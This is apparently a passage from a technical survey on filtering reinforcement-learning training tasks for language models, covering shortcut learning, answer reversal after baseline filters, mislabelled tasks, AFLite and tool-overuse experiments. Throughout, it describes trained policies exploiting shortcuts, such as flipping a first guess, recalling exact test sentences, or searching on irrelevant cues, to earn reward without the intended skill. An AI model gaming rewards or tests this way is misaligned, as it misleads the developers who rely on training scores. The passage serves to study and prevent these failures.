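| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 9% |
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 50% |

A share of 17% is above the level at which ordinary training succeeded in all three grid worlds. If training stops within 0.02 of the best average, the limit ε/α means that a policy could take the shortcut on every distinguishing task when their share is 1%, but on at most 12% of them when it is 17%. This assumes that the shortcut earns nothing on these tasks, that the skill always earns the full reward, and that training on the filtered set gets equally close to its best average. The last assumption is doubtful because the retained tasks are harder.

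A strict filter also discards some of the tasks it is meant to keep. If the baseline has a 10% chance of solving each distinguishing task by luck on each try, a rule that discards any task solved at least once in eight tries removes 57% of these tasks. The share of distinguishing tasks among those kept then rises to 8% instead of 17%. A more lenient filter would keep more of them, but also more of the other tasks.

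The retained tasks that don't distinguish the shortcut from the skill also affect training. Some are solvable by the shortcut, which happened to miss them during filtering, and these still reward it. Others can't be solved by either the shortcut or the skill, so they waste computing time without rewarding either. Two retained sets with the same share of distinguishing tasks can therefore train the policy quite differently.

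Filtering late may be less effective than filtering from the start. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to seek one coloured shape and then another. The agents kept some preference for features of their first goal even when the second goal lacked them. If both goals shared a feature, such as colour, the agents came to value the new feature much less than they otherwise would have. A policy that has already learned a shortcut on unfiltered tasks may likewise keep it. However, the mazes in this comparison had only one object each, so the agents were never penalized for pursuing the old goal. Tasks that the shortcut can't solve do penalize it, and might undo it faster.

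### When the share does not rise

A filter can't create distinguishing tasks, so if the pool has none, their share stays at zero. The version of ACCEL in the main experiments had the same limitation, because its edits never moved the cheese out of the corner. In a separate experiment, edits could put the cheese anywhere, and ACCEL learned the true goal even when the starting mixture had no distinguishing levels. The equivalent for a language model is to write new questions on which the shortcut fails.

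Without such tasks, training tends to favour whichever strategy the policy used more to begin with. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a policy that chooses among fixed strategies with probabilities w. Each strategy has a score that determines its probability, and training changes the score of strategy i at the rate

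w_i × (average reward of strategy i − average reward of the policy).

Suppose a policy answers from memory 60% of the time, does research 30% of the time and writes nonsense 10% of the time, and that memory and research always succeed. The policy's average reward is 0.9, so the score for memory rises at a rate of 0.06 and the score for research at 0.03. The gap between the two scores widens in memory's favor, although both strategies earn the same reward.

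Barzdukas and colleagues also taught a small language model to answer as either "Alice" or "Bob", about equally often. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. After reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on those questions and fell from 40% to zero when the same questions were labelled B. The setup is artificial, but it shows that training can select a strategy for its reward on the training tasks, whatever that strategy does elsewhere.

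The gain also disappears if the baseline strategy is not the shortcut that the policy finds. Suppose 99% of a pool's questions have leaked answers that a policy could copy. If a filter removes the questions that a model can answer from memory, about 99% of the remaining questions still reward copying, unless leaked questions happen to be easier to answer from memory.

Even in a simple game, people can misjudge which shortcut a policy has learned. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level or just running right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting it pass through the wall, and it kept going in all 114 trials. In another of their mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. A trainer who expected it to follow shape rather than color would have filtered for the wrong shortcut.

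### A strong solver beside a weak one

Regret-based methods don't need to know the shortcut in advance, because any strategy that falls short of the best achievable return has regret. The two-model filters of Cheng and colleagues and of the Beam team share some of this advantage. When every attempt earns 0 or 1, a model's average return on a task is its pass rate, so

estimated regret = pass rate of the strong model − pass rate of the weak model.

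This is PAIRED's comparison, with the strong model as the antagonist and the weak model as the protagonist. If the strong model solves a task in 12 of 16 attempts and the weak model in 2 of 16, the estimate is 0.625. If both always succeed or both always fail, the estimate is zero.

The gap between the strong and weak models is a rough estimate of the policy's regret. The most serious error occurs when the strong model also takes the shortcut. Both models then fail on a distinguishing task, the gap is zero, and a filter that requires a gap discards the task that would have exposed the shortcut. The keys-and-chests estimates failed in a similar way, by setting the best achievable return too low. The weak model may also be a poor stand-in for the policy. If the weak model fails because it can't do the arithmetic, while the policy would get the answer by a shortcut, the gap is wide even though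 the policy has little regret.

A gap can also reflect accidental differences. When Jiang and colleagues applied PAIRED to a racing game, it often produced simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. Dennis and colleagues subtract the protagonist's average from the antagonist's best attempt, which helps identify solvable but difficult tasks. On the coin question, however, one lucky guess would bring that estimate to about 0.5, while the difference between the two averages would be about zero.

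*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, likens regret to the learnability signal that trainers use to choose tasks for reasoning models. Both measures rate mastered and impossible tasks as useless, but they rank the rest differently. On a solvable task with a pass rate of 5%, learnability, p(1 − p), is only 0.05, while regret can be as high as 0.95. If the policy fails that task because it relies on a shortcut, regret rightly gives the task high priority. But selecting a task doesn't make the policy solve it, and at that pass rate most groups of eight rollouts contain no success. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had yet studied whether choosing tasks by learnability prevents goal misgeneralization.

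All these methods assume that the reward is correct on the distinguishing tasks. This is easy to ensure in the grid worlds, because the program tracks the cheese's location. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption and concede that real reward functions may be wrong in these unusual cases. A mistaken answer key or a lenient verifier can reward the shortcut on a task that ought to penalize it, and a filter that makes such tasks more common then strengthens the shortcut it was supposed to remove.

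## Can the filter itself create a new shortcut?

Filtering can create a new shortcut, especially when a task has only a few possible answers. A baseline filter keeps the tasks that the baseline gets wrong, so a model trained on them can learn to rule out the baseline's answer. The filter also keeps tasks with wrong answer keys, because even a competent baseline fails those. Builders of language datasets ran into both problems years before developers filtered tasks for reasoning models.

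### The opposite of the first guess

If a deterministic baseline answers 800 of 1,000 yes/no questions correctly, the filter discards those 800 and keeps the 200 that the baseline got wrong. A policy that can reproduce the baseline's answers and flip them then scores 100% on the remaining questions without the intended skill.

The policy can easily reproduce the baseline's answer if the baseline is the policy itself, answering without a chain of thought. It then only has to give the opposite of its first guess. This new shortcut fails only on tasks where the first guess is right, and the filter has discarded all of those. On fresh questions from the original pool, a policy that used the shortcut would score 20%.

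With n options, a model that avoids the baseline's choice and guesses among the rest is right with probability 1/(n − 1) instead of 1/n. Chance accuracy rises from 25% to 33% with four options, but only from 10% to 11% with ten.

A well-known benchmark of school science questions has this property. In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) sorted 7,787 multiple-choice questions with two simple solvers. One searched a large collection of web text for each answer option, and the other measured how often the words of the question and the option occur together. The 2,590 questions that both solvers got wrong became the "Challenge Set". On its test portion, the solvers score 1.0% and 2.0%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Their scores are above zero because they get part credit for ties. Either solver's choice can therefore be ruled out on almost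 every question.

The clue is much weaker when it comes from a different solver. When Clark and colleagues reran the search solver on another collection of text, it scored 20.3%, still below chance, probably because both collections contained some of the same misleading sentences. But someone guessing blindly while avoiding this version's choices would score only about 27%.

### Sampling and extra baselines

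Language models usually sample their answers, so a baseline may say yes on one try and no on the next. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer in 80% of tries, and that answer is correct on 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A filter that removes every question the model answers correctly in a single try keeps about 160 of the 800 questions where the preferred answer is right and 160 of the 200 where it is wrong. On the remaining questions, reversing the preferred answer does no better than guessing.

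This balance disappears if the filter makes several tries and discards a question after any success:

| Tries per question | Questions kept out of 1,000 | Share where the opposite of the preferred answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | 50% |
| 2 | 160 | 80% |
| 4 | 83 | 98% |
| 8 | 34 | over 99.9% |

With eight tries, the number used in Kimi's guessing test, almost all the yes/no questions left would therefore be ones on which the model is confidently wrong. Kimi's developers avoid this by excluding true/false and multiple-choice questions.

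Using several different baselines catches more shortcuts, but it can also reveal more about the answers to the questions that are kept. If the filter discards every yes/no question that any baseline solves, all the baselines gave the same wrong answer to each remaining question, so the other answer is correct. If two baselines chose different wrong options on a four-option question, only two options are left, and chance accuracy rises from 25% to 50%.

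A more lenient rule works better here. Suppose three baselines each solve 80% of the yes/no questions, independently of one another, and the filter discards a question only if all three solve it. Each baseline is then right on 59% of the retained questions, so neither copying its answers nor reversing them works well. But the filter keeps nearly half the pool, including many questions that a shortcut can solve.

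### Open-ended answers

Reversal is much less useful when there are many possible answers. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, ruling out one guess leaves 999 others. But the problem can return if only a few of the possible answers are plausible. Suppose a model asked for a country's capital names the largest city in 60% of its tries and the real capital in 30%. A filter that checks only the most likely answer keeps the question, and a policy can then earn the reward by giving its second choice.

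Eight sampled tries would have a 94% chance of including the real capital, so the filter would usually discard the question. Repeated sampling therefore makes reversal less useful on open questions, where further tries can rule out all the plausible guesses and still leave thousands of other answers. It makes reversal more useful on yes/no questions, because ruling out one answer leaves only the other.

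### Wrong labels

A label is whatever the verifier checks a result against, such as a reference answer or a set of tests. Suppose 5% of the labels in a pool of 1,000 tasks are wrong, and the baseline solves 80% of the correctly labelled tasks and none of the others. The filter keeps 190 of the 950 correctly labelled tasks and all 50 of the wrongly labelled ones, so wrong labels make up 50 of 240, or 21%. In general, if w is the share of wrong labels before filtering and b is the share of correctly labelled tasks that the baseline solves, then

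share of wrong labels after filtering = w / (w + (1 − w)(1 − b)).

| Wrong labels before filtering | Baseline solves 50% | Solves 80% | Solves 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 17% |
| 5% | 10% | 21% | 51% |
| 10% | 18% | 36% | 69% |

One remedy is to keep a task only if a strong model can solve it, as two-model filters do. Suppose the strong model solves 60% of the 190 remaining tasks with correct labels and matches the wrong label on 2% of the 50 mislabelled tasks. The filter then keeps 114 correctly labelled tasks and one mislabelled task, so the share of wrong labels falls to 0.9%.

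The check also discards 76 sound tasks, including every task that no current model can solve. This loss matters most to a developer training the strongest model available, who has no stronger model to run the check and may need those tasks most.

The calculation also assumes that models rarely reproduce a wrong label, which isn't always true. Cheng and colleagues suspect that weak models have sometimes memorised a flawed question together with its wrong answer, so they discard tasks that the weak model solves more often than the strong one.

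*Magistral* (2025), a paper about a reasoning model from the company Mistral, describes another check. The developers sample 16 answers to each problem and discard the problem if most agree on an answer that contradicts the label. This can catch wrong labels that the model occasionally matches. But it can also remove good distinguishing tasks, because a tempting shortcut can lead most attempts to the same wrong answer.

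### How much harm wrong labels do

Under GRPO, the policy learns nothing about the answer from a wrong label that no rollout matches, though the rollouts waste computing time. The harm comes from wrong labels that the policy sometimes matches. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, replacing labels with wrong answers that the model itself had produced. Accuracy fell by 1.5% when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8% when all were wrong. With half the labels wrong, dynamic sampling did no better than plain GRPO.

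Real errors can also be harmful. Zhu and Kang checked 600 tasks that ask for a database query and corrected 372 of them. Across five models, training on the original versions gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. These figures don't apply directly to a filtered set, where most of the wrong labels are ones the baseline failed to match.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly on SWE-Gym, a collection of repair tasks from public software projects in which hidden tests decide the reward. Two AI models looked for tests that might reject a correct repair, then checked their suspicions by writing an alternative repair that followed the task description and running the tests on it. Among the tasks that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved in eight attempts, 74% had a test that rejected correct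 repairs, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) found a similar pattern in another collection of programming tasks, where those a model never solved were much more often low-quality.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the model on different sets of 512 tasks, three times on each, and tested it on two benchmarks from other software projects.

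| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original tasks, with never-solved ones replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |

Auditing the labels helped slightly on average, but replacing the never-solved tasks did not. The scores of individual runs on the original and audited sets overlap on each benchmark. The training records suggest a reason for the difference. Faulty tasks that the model never solved made up 11.1% of the rollout groups in the original set but 0.9% of the groups with mixed results. Faulty tasks that it sometimes solved made up about a fifth of the mixed groups, and a filter on the pass rate keeps those tasks.

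One of these tasks required a warning about an outdated feature but did not specify the wording, while the hidden test accepted only the exact sentence from the original project. All eight rollouts in one group added a warning. The two that reproduced the sentence earned the reward, and four others failed only because of the wording. The test therefore rewarded recall of the original code, which is the kind of shortcut a baseline filter should remove. Requiring a strong model to succeed would not catch the error, because a strong model that remembers the sentence would pass.

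The experiment also shows that discarding every task the model never solves would remove some it could learn from. The model earned a reward in 7.6% of training rollouts on never-solved tasks that passed the audit, compared with 0.8% on the faulty ones. Some faulty tasks could also be repaired. After the team added one missing sentence to a task description, the model succeeded in seven of eight attempts, up from zero.

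### AFLite and WinoGrande

*WINOGRANDE* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced a more careful filter for a dataset of sentences, each with a blank and two possible words to fill it. In one, Robert woke up at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, and the reader must choose which of them had less time to get ready for school. Some of the sentences gave the answer away by their tone. If a monkey loved the balls and ignored the blocks because he found one of them exciting, a model can choose the balls by matching "exciting" to "loved", without understanding the scene.

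The team removed such problems with an algorithm called AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering:

1. Fine-tune a language model, RoBERTa, on about 6,000 of the 53,000 problems, then set those 6,000 aside.
2. Use this model to turn each remaining problem into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
3. Train 64 simple linear classifiers on the embeddings, each on a different random sample of 10,000 problems, and have each one predict the answers to the problems outside its sample.
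4. Score each problem by the share of these predictions that are correct, and remove the 500 highest-scoring problems, or fewer if fewer score at least 75%.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 on the problems that are left, until a round removes fewer than 500 or no more than 10,000 remain.

This left 12,282 problems. Because the algorithm trains new classifiers in every round, it has some protection against reversal. Suppose a cue points to the right answer in 8,000 of 10,000 problems. A filter that discards all 8,000 at once leaves a set in which the cue always points the wrong way. If AFLite removes 500 of them per round, 2,000 are left after 12 rounds, along with the 2,000 where the cue misleads. New classifiers can then learn nothing from the cue, so the algorithm has no reason to remove more. (Real problems contain many overlapping cues, so the balance would be less exact.)

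Trainers could use this idea to check a fixed baseline. After filtering, they could train a small model to answer some of the retained tasks without reasoning, then test it on the rest. If it beats chance, the retained set still contains a shortcut, possibly a reversed one.

In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues measured how AFLite affected SNLI, a dataset of 550,000 sentence pairs. For each pair, the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. RoBERTa scored 92.6% on the original dataset but 62.6% when the team trained and tested it on a heavily filtered version. Human accuracy fell too, from 88.1% to 77.8%, so some of the remaining examples were probably ambiguous or mislabelled. RoBERTa scored 72.1% on a set of the same size produced by a simpler filter, which used a single model only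 once, so repeated filtering evidently removed more of what the model was exploiting.

Filtering also improved performance on some new kinds of data. The next table gives the accuracy of models trained on three versions of SNLI when tested on HANS, which was built to catch models that judge sentence pairs by shared words and phrases. The filter in this comparison was less strict and kept 182,000 pairs.

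| Type of misleading overlap | All 550,000 pairs | Random 182,000 | Filtered 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| Second sentence is a run of words from the first | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| Second sentence is a grammatical unit of the first | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |

On other tests of the same skill, the gains over the full dataset were small or absent. An image classifier scored 10.4% on a set of difficult photographs after training on a filtered 40% of ImageNet, compared with 8.5% after training on a random 40% and 20.6% after training on all of it. Discarding easy examples removed useful training data along with some misleading cues.

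AFLite does not always accumulate wrong labels. In a test with artificial data, Le Bras and colleagues flipped the labels of some examples, and the filter removed most of them, presumably because the cue they had added to the data still predicted the flipped labels. A filter is more likely to keep isolated mistakes, which follow no pattern that the baseline could learn.

### The choice of baseline

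Which examples remain after filtering depends on the model used to filter them. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied a version of AFLite to the test portions of four language datasets, filtering with each of 18 models in turn. Filtering with stronger models generally left harder sets. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model.

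The ranking of the 18 models also changed from one filtered set to the next. All but the weakest dropped several places on a test filtered by a copy of the same pretrained model. The filter had selected questions that model in particular got wrong, along with questions that were hard for all the models.

Phang and colleagues also checked how much human annotators agreed on the labels in two of the datasets. Agreement was lower on the examples that remained after filtering with stronger baselines, so some of these were probably ambiguous or mislabeled. They suggest combining several different baselines, which might make the test fairer to each model but would still select examples that annotators disagree on.

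The policy or a closely related model is the best baseline for detecting recall, but it also shares the policy's first guesses, so the policy can more easily learn to reverse them. Better detection of recall is probably worth this risk on open questions, but probably not on yes/no questions.

### Keeping some easy tasks

The simplest protection against reversal is to put back some of the tasks that the baseline solved. Balancing the answers alone is not enough, because a retained set can have equal numbers of yes and no answers while the baseline is wrong on every question. If each task has n options, the baseline should be right on 1/n of the tasks, so that neither copying its choice nor avoiding it beats chance. For 300 four-option questions that the baseline failed, the trainer would put back 100 that it solved, and for 300 yes/no questions, the trainer would put back 300.

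WinoGrande gives another reason to keep easy tasks. When Sakaguchi and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on the 9,248 filtered training problems, it did no better than chance on the filtered test. When they trained it on 10,234 problems from the larger set, which included the easy ones, it scored 74.7% on the same test. The model evidently learned something from the easy problems that helped it on the hard ones. This was supervised training on the correct answers, so the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

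No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether a baseline filter teaches a policy to reverse its first guess during reinforcement learning. Existing studies cover other side effects of dropping easy tasks. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that models gradually forget how to solve easy problems when they train on hard ones. Cheng and colleagues found that filtering by difficulty improved results in the field used for training but harmed transfer to other fields.

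Filtering may also make answers longer. Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025), in *Shorter but not Worse*, argue that a policy trained mainly on hard problems learns to associate long answers with success. They kept moderately easy problems in the mix, gave them extra weight, and then trained on progressively harder ones. The average answer of their 4-billion-parameter model shrank from about 11,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 5,700, while its average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 61.7% to 68.6%. But they did not train a version without the easy problems, and the 16,000-token limit on each answer during training could also have shortened the answers. The proposed mechanism is also incomplete. GRPO compares rollouts only within a task, so it favours long answers only if they succeed more often than short ones on the same problem.

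Some developers already return a few easy tasks to the training set. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), on a series of Nvidia reasoning models, describes removing problems that the policy always or never solved in the latest pass through the data. Each easy problem then has a 1% chance of returning, in case the policy forgets how to solve it, and each hard one a 10% chance, in case the policy has since learned to. That may be enough to limit forgetting, but the baseline would have to be right on half the training set to prevent reversal on yes/no questions.

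## Does the policy learn when the harder skill is needed?

A strict filter can prevent the policy from learning to tell when the harder skill is needed. Suppose a trainer discards every question that a model can answer from memory and trains the policy to search on the rest. "Always search" and "search when memory fails" then produce the same behaviour on every training question, so they receive the same reward. After training, the policy will face easy questions again, but it will have had no practice at recognising them.

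Putting the easy questions back is not enough, because a search usually finds those answers too and earns the same reward. Suppose memory is enough for a share e of the training questions, one search always finds the answer, and each search costs c. A policy that always searches earns 1 − c on average. One that searches only when memory fails earns 1 − (1 − e)c, which is more by

e × c.

The gap in average reward between searching only when needed and always searching is zero if a filter has removed the easy questions or if searching carries no penalty. If half the questions are easy and a search lowers the reward by 0.05, the gap is 0.025. If only 1% are easy, it is 0.0005, so a policy that still searches every time could finish training very close to the best average reward.

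In practice, one strategy is usually more reliable than the other. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, point out that calling a tool is worthwhile when it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than the penalty for the call. Without a penalty, even a tiny difference in accuracy determines which strategy is favoured, so an outcome reward can push the model towards or away from tools. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a Python interpreter, it went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls per problem. Mao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ToolVision*, trained a model to examine images with tools such as a text reader and an object detector, and its tool calls fell to zero under an outcome reward. They think this happened because calls often failed, so answering directly was safer.

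### Easy questions and a cost on searching

The most direct evidence on both parts of the formula comes from *Reinforced Internal-External Knowledge Synergistic Reasoning for Efficient Adaptive Search Agent* (2025). It trains a search agent, IKEA, on equal numbers of questions that the starting model can and can't answer from memory. Correct answers earn more reward when they use fewer searches, and wrong answers earn a little if the agent searched. The researchers also trained versions on only one kind of question, and a version without the search-related reward. The table shows their results for a 3-billion-parameter model, averaged over four test sets.

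| Training questions | Search-related reward | Searches per easy question | Searches per hard question | Accuracy on easy | Accuracy on hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half easy, half hard | Yes | 1.05 | 1.10 | 70.4% | 26.5% |
| Half easy, half hard | No | 1.77 | 1.94 | 67.7% | 29.4% |
| Hard only | Yes | 1.41 | 1.47 | 63.0% | 29.4% |
| Easy only | Yes | 0.27 | 0.72 | 66.6% | 19.9% |

(The paper prints 0.35% for the hard-only version on one of the hard test sets. This is almost certainly a slip for 35%, which the table uses.)

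Removing either the easy questions or the search-related reward increased searching, as the formula suggests. Training on hard questions alone also lowered accuracy on easy ones by seven points, perhaps because search results sometimes led the policy to change an answer it would otherwise have gotten right. But the policy trained on an equal mix of easy and hard questions searched almost as often on the easy ones as on the hard ones, so it learned to search less without learning much about when searching was needed. A 7-billion-parameter version distinguished the two better, averaging 0.67 searches per easy question and 1.14 per hard one.

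*R1-Searcher* (2025) reports that a policy trained without the difficult questions searched less and wrote shorter answers, but its accuracy was 3.4 points lower on average over three datasets.

Some evidence suggests that a policy trained to use long chains of tools can still switch to a shorter route. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a policy on simple map queries that required a chain of several tools, then added a new tool that did the whole job in one call. The policy switched to the new tool, although its reward did not penalise long chains. However, the new tool came with a description of what it did, whereas a question that the policy could answer from memory comes with no similar indication that tools are unnecessary.

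### A cue that triggers a search

A policy can also learn to use a tool for the wrong reason. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 500 factual questions, where web search helps, and 500 math questions, where a Python interpreter helps. In each run, they attached one irrelevant cue to every question in one of the two groups. Three cues suggested searching: a label resembling an entry in a web index, a tag with the word "REFERENCE", and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags, a format common in systems that look up documents. Three others, such as a notebook cell header, suggested programming.

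The team then gave the trained policy each test question twice, with and without the cue. The two versions were otherwise identical, so a consistent difference in tool use must come from the cue. The next table shows how often policies searched on mathematics problems after training with a search cue on the factual questions. The last column comes from separate runs that also penalised unnecessary tool calls.

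| Cue | Test | Searches with cue | Searches without cue | Difference (points) | Searches with cue, after training with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | GSM8K | 40.1% | 0.9% | 39.2 | 0.2% |
| Web-index label | DeepMath | 22.6% | 2.7% | 19.9 | 0.0% |
| Reference tag | GSM8K | 21.3% | 1.2% | 20.1 | 0.1% |
| Reference tag | DeepMath | 9.5% | 1.8% | 7.7 | 0.2% |
| Answer format | GSM8K | 9.5% | 0.0% | 9.5 | 0.3% |
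| Answer format | DeepMath | 23.4% | 1.7% | 21.7 | 0.0% |

For policies trained without any cue, the difference was never more than 1.8 points. The web-index label raised needless searching on GSM8K by 39 points but lowered accuracy only from 84.4% to 83.0%, so a trainer who watched only accuracy would probably have missed the problem.

Programming cues on the mathematical questions had no comparable effect. Any increase in the policy's Python calls on factual questions was within the ordinary variation between runs. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how well the policy had learned each task. Its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions during training, but stayed between 45% and 50% on mathematics.

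But the programming cues might have been weaker, so the team swapped the cues between the two sets of questions. Programming cues on the factual questions raised needless searching by at most 3.5 points, even though the policy had learned to search well. Search cues on the mathematical questions produced no clear rise in Python calls. The shortcut seems to require both a tool the policy has learned to use well and a cue that suits the tool. The evidence that the policy must have learned to use the tool well is thin, because search was the only tool it got better at using, and search and Python differ in many other ways. A longer run in which the policy also learned the mathematics would be a better test.

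This experiment varied cues, not filters, so it is only indirect evidence about filtering. But a filter could create a similar pattern. If a trainer removes every research-style question that the policy can answer from memory, all the remaining ones need a search, and the policy may learn to search based on the style.

The study's closest test of a remedy for this was a series of runs that varied what share of the questions with the answer-format cue were search questions. When all of them were, the cue raised searching on DeepMath by 21.7 points. The rise was about 12 points at 90% and 80%, and zero at 70%. A moderate share of counterexamples might therefore be enough to prevent the shortcut. However, each setting had a single run of 30 training steps, and the rise at 50% was 2.1 points, so the exact threshold is unreliable.

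For the penalty in the last column of the table, a second language model, GPT-5 Nano, reads the question and each tool call and judges whether a competent model could have answered correctly without the tool. If so, the reward falls by 0.5, so two such calls cancel the reward for a correct answer. With the penalty, needless searches almost disappeared, and accuracy on the cued GSM8K problems was between 91.8% and 92.8%, compared with 81.6% to 86.4% without it. But the team reports these results only for mathematics, where never searching is the right policy, so a policy that had stopped searching altogether would look just as good. Results on factual questions would show whether the trained policy still searched when it should.

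### Longer answers to problems already solved

When a policy over-applies long reasoning, its answers get longer. In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed a set of problems that a model solved in every rollout at the start of training. These problems give no signal under GRPO, yet the answers kept getting longer, on both training and test problems. They call this "length shift". Words such as "wait" and "however", which often introduce another round of checking, became more common on both easy and hard problems.

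Their explanation is that a habit rewarded on hard problems spreads to easy ones because the policy uses the same parameters for both. This supplies a missing step in Bounhar and colleagues' argument that training without easy problems lengthens answers.

The proposed remedy, Dynamic Outlier Truncation, acts only on problems that every rollout solves. It computes the mean and standard deviation of the answers' lengths and sets a cutoff at

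mean length + 3 × standard deviation.

The method cuts off any answer that exceeds the length threshold by at least 32 tokens and scores it again. The shortened answer has usually lost its final result, so it now counts as wrong, and the group again has differing rewards to learn from. If this happens to one of 32 rollouts, that rollout gets an advantage of −5.6 and each of the others gets +0.18. The method needs large groups because, among eight rollouts, no length can be more than about 2.65 standard deviations above the mean, so the cutoff would never apply.

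The method alters only about 0.5% of answers. On the 2024 AIME, a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 30.0% to 52.2% while its average answer shrank from about 15,500 tokens to 5,200. A 32-billion-parameter model improved from 72.4% to 73.2% with answers 60% shorter. A training limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer probably caused some of the shortening. With a limit of about 4,000, the larger model's accuracy fell to 65.3%, so pressure to shorten answers can also remove reasoning that the policy needs.

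A difficulty filter would discard exactly the groups that this method uses, although they are the safest place to teach the policy to stop.

### Testing the policy without the skill text

Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill0.5*, also give easy tasks a separate purpose, but they want the policy to rely more on outside help. Their policy performs household tasks in a text game or shops in a simulated online store. Its prompt includes "skills", which are short written instructions for the kind of task at hand. The method sorts tasks by the policy's current pass rate:

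- If the policy never succeeds, it tries again with extra general advice. Training then teaches it to reproduce any successful attempts without the advice.
- If its pass rate is above zero but no higher than the recent average, it trains with ordinary GRPO.
- If its pass rate is above the recent average, it attempts the task again with the skill text removed.

For the easy tasks, the method subtracts the pass rate without the text from the pass rate with it. If the difference is below the recent average, the method lowers the advantage of every rollout on that task. Suppose the policy succeeds seven times out of eight with the text and six out of eight without it, a difference of 0.125. If the recent average is 0.4 and the spread is 0.2, the adjustment is about −1.4. A successful rollout's advantage then drops from +0.38 to about −1, so training discourages successful rollouts too.

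The full method succeeded on 93.1% of familiar household tasks and 58.5% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 89.6% and 52.8% for a version without this check. These percentages are consistent with test sets of 87 and 53 tasks, so each gap is only about three tasks.

A small difference may mean that the policy is ignoring instructions it should follow, which Zhu and colleagues want to prevent. It may also mean that the policy has learned the task and no longer needs the instructions. The method penalises both cases. A trainer who wanted restraint could instead use the same comparison to reward the policy for not using the instructions when it succeeds equally well without them.

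### Charging for effort

The simplest way to teach the policy not to use the skill unnecessarily is to keep some easy tasks and subtract a small penalty from the reward for each use. GRPO can amplify this penalty because it normalizes rewards within each group. Suppose all eight rollouts on an easy question are correct, four with one search and four with none, and the penalty is 0.05 per search. The rewards are 0.95 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.025, so the advantages are −1 for the rollouts that searched and +1 for the others, the same values as if half the rollouts had failed. Dynamic sampling would discard this group if it filtered only on whether the answers were correct.

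Zeng and colleagues tested a penalty of 0.05 per tool call on correct answers, starting from models already trained on outcomes. The 7-billion-parameter model's rounds of tool calls per problem fell from 2.2 to 0.3 on GSM8K and from 8.6 to 2.5 on the 2025 AIME. Its average accuracy over three tests fell by about one point, while a 32-billion-parameter model's rose slightly. The smaller model still used the tool far more on competition problems than on grade-school ones, which suggests that it had learned something about when to use the tool.

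The same penalty worked less well for web search. In *AdaSearch*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) first examined an existing 7-billion-parameter model trained only on outcomes. It searched on every question, although it could have answered 27.6% of them from memory. They then trained 3-billion-parameter models in several ways on a balanced mix of easy and hard questions. The table gives averages over seven test sets.

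| Training method | Accuracy | Skipped the search when memory was enough | Direct answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 38.1% | 0% | Almost no direct answers |
| Charge of 0.05 per search | 33.2% | 76.8% | 36.1% |
| Bonus for the right decision | 34.1% | 70.3% | 42.0% |
| Separate training of the decision | 36.0% | 68.8% | 45.1% |

When searching was penalized, nearly two thirds of the answers the policy gave without searching were wrong. It had learned to avoid searching, often on questions that required it. This differs from the result in mathematics, plausibly because a model can check a calculation by hand but may be unable to tell a false memory from a true one.

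### Rewarding the decision

A trainer can instead reward the choice of whether to search. The bonus in the table adds 0.5 if the policy searches on a question the starting model usually got wrong from memory, or doesn't search on one it usually got right. The starting model's results go out of date as the policy learns, and Lin and colleagues suspect this limits the method.

AdaSearch trains the decision to search separately from the ability to answer. In the first stage, the policy practises answering each question both from memory and with search. AdaSearch then samples several answers from memory and labels the question "yes" if at least half are correct. A closed-book filter makes the same measurement, but it discards the easy questions instead of labelling them. In the second stage, the policy reasons about whether it can answer from memory, says yes or no, and earns a reward if it matches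 the label. After a strict filter, almost every label would be "no", and the policy could earn nearly full reward by always choosing to search.

AdaSearch made 34% to 38% fewer searches than outcome training and came closest to its accuracy, but still scored about two points lower. More than half of its direct answers were wrong, though searching might not have corrected all of them. If searches are safe and use few resources, always searching may be better for models this small.

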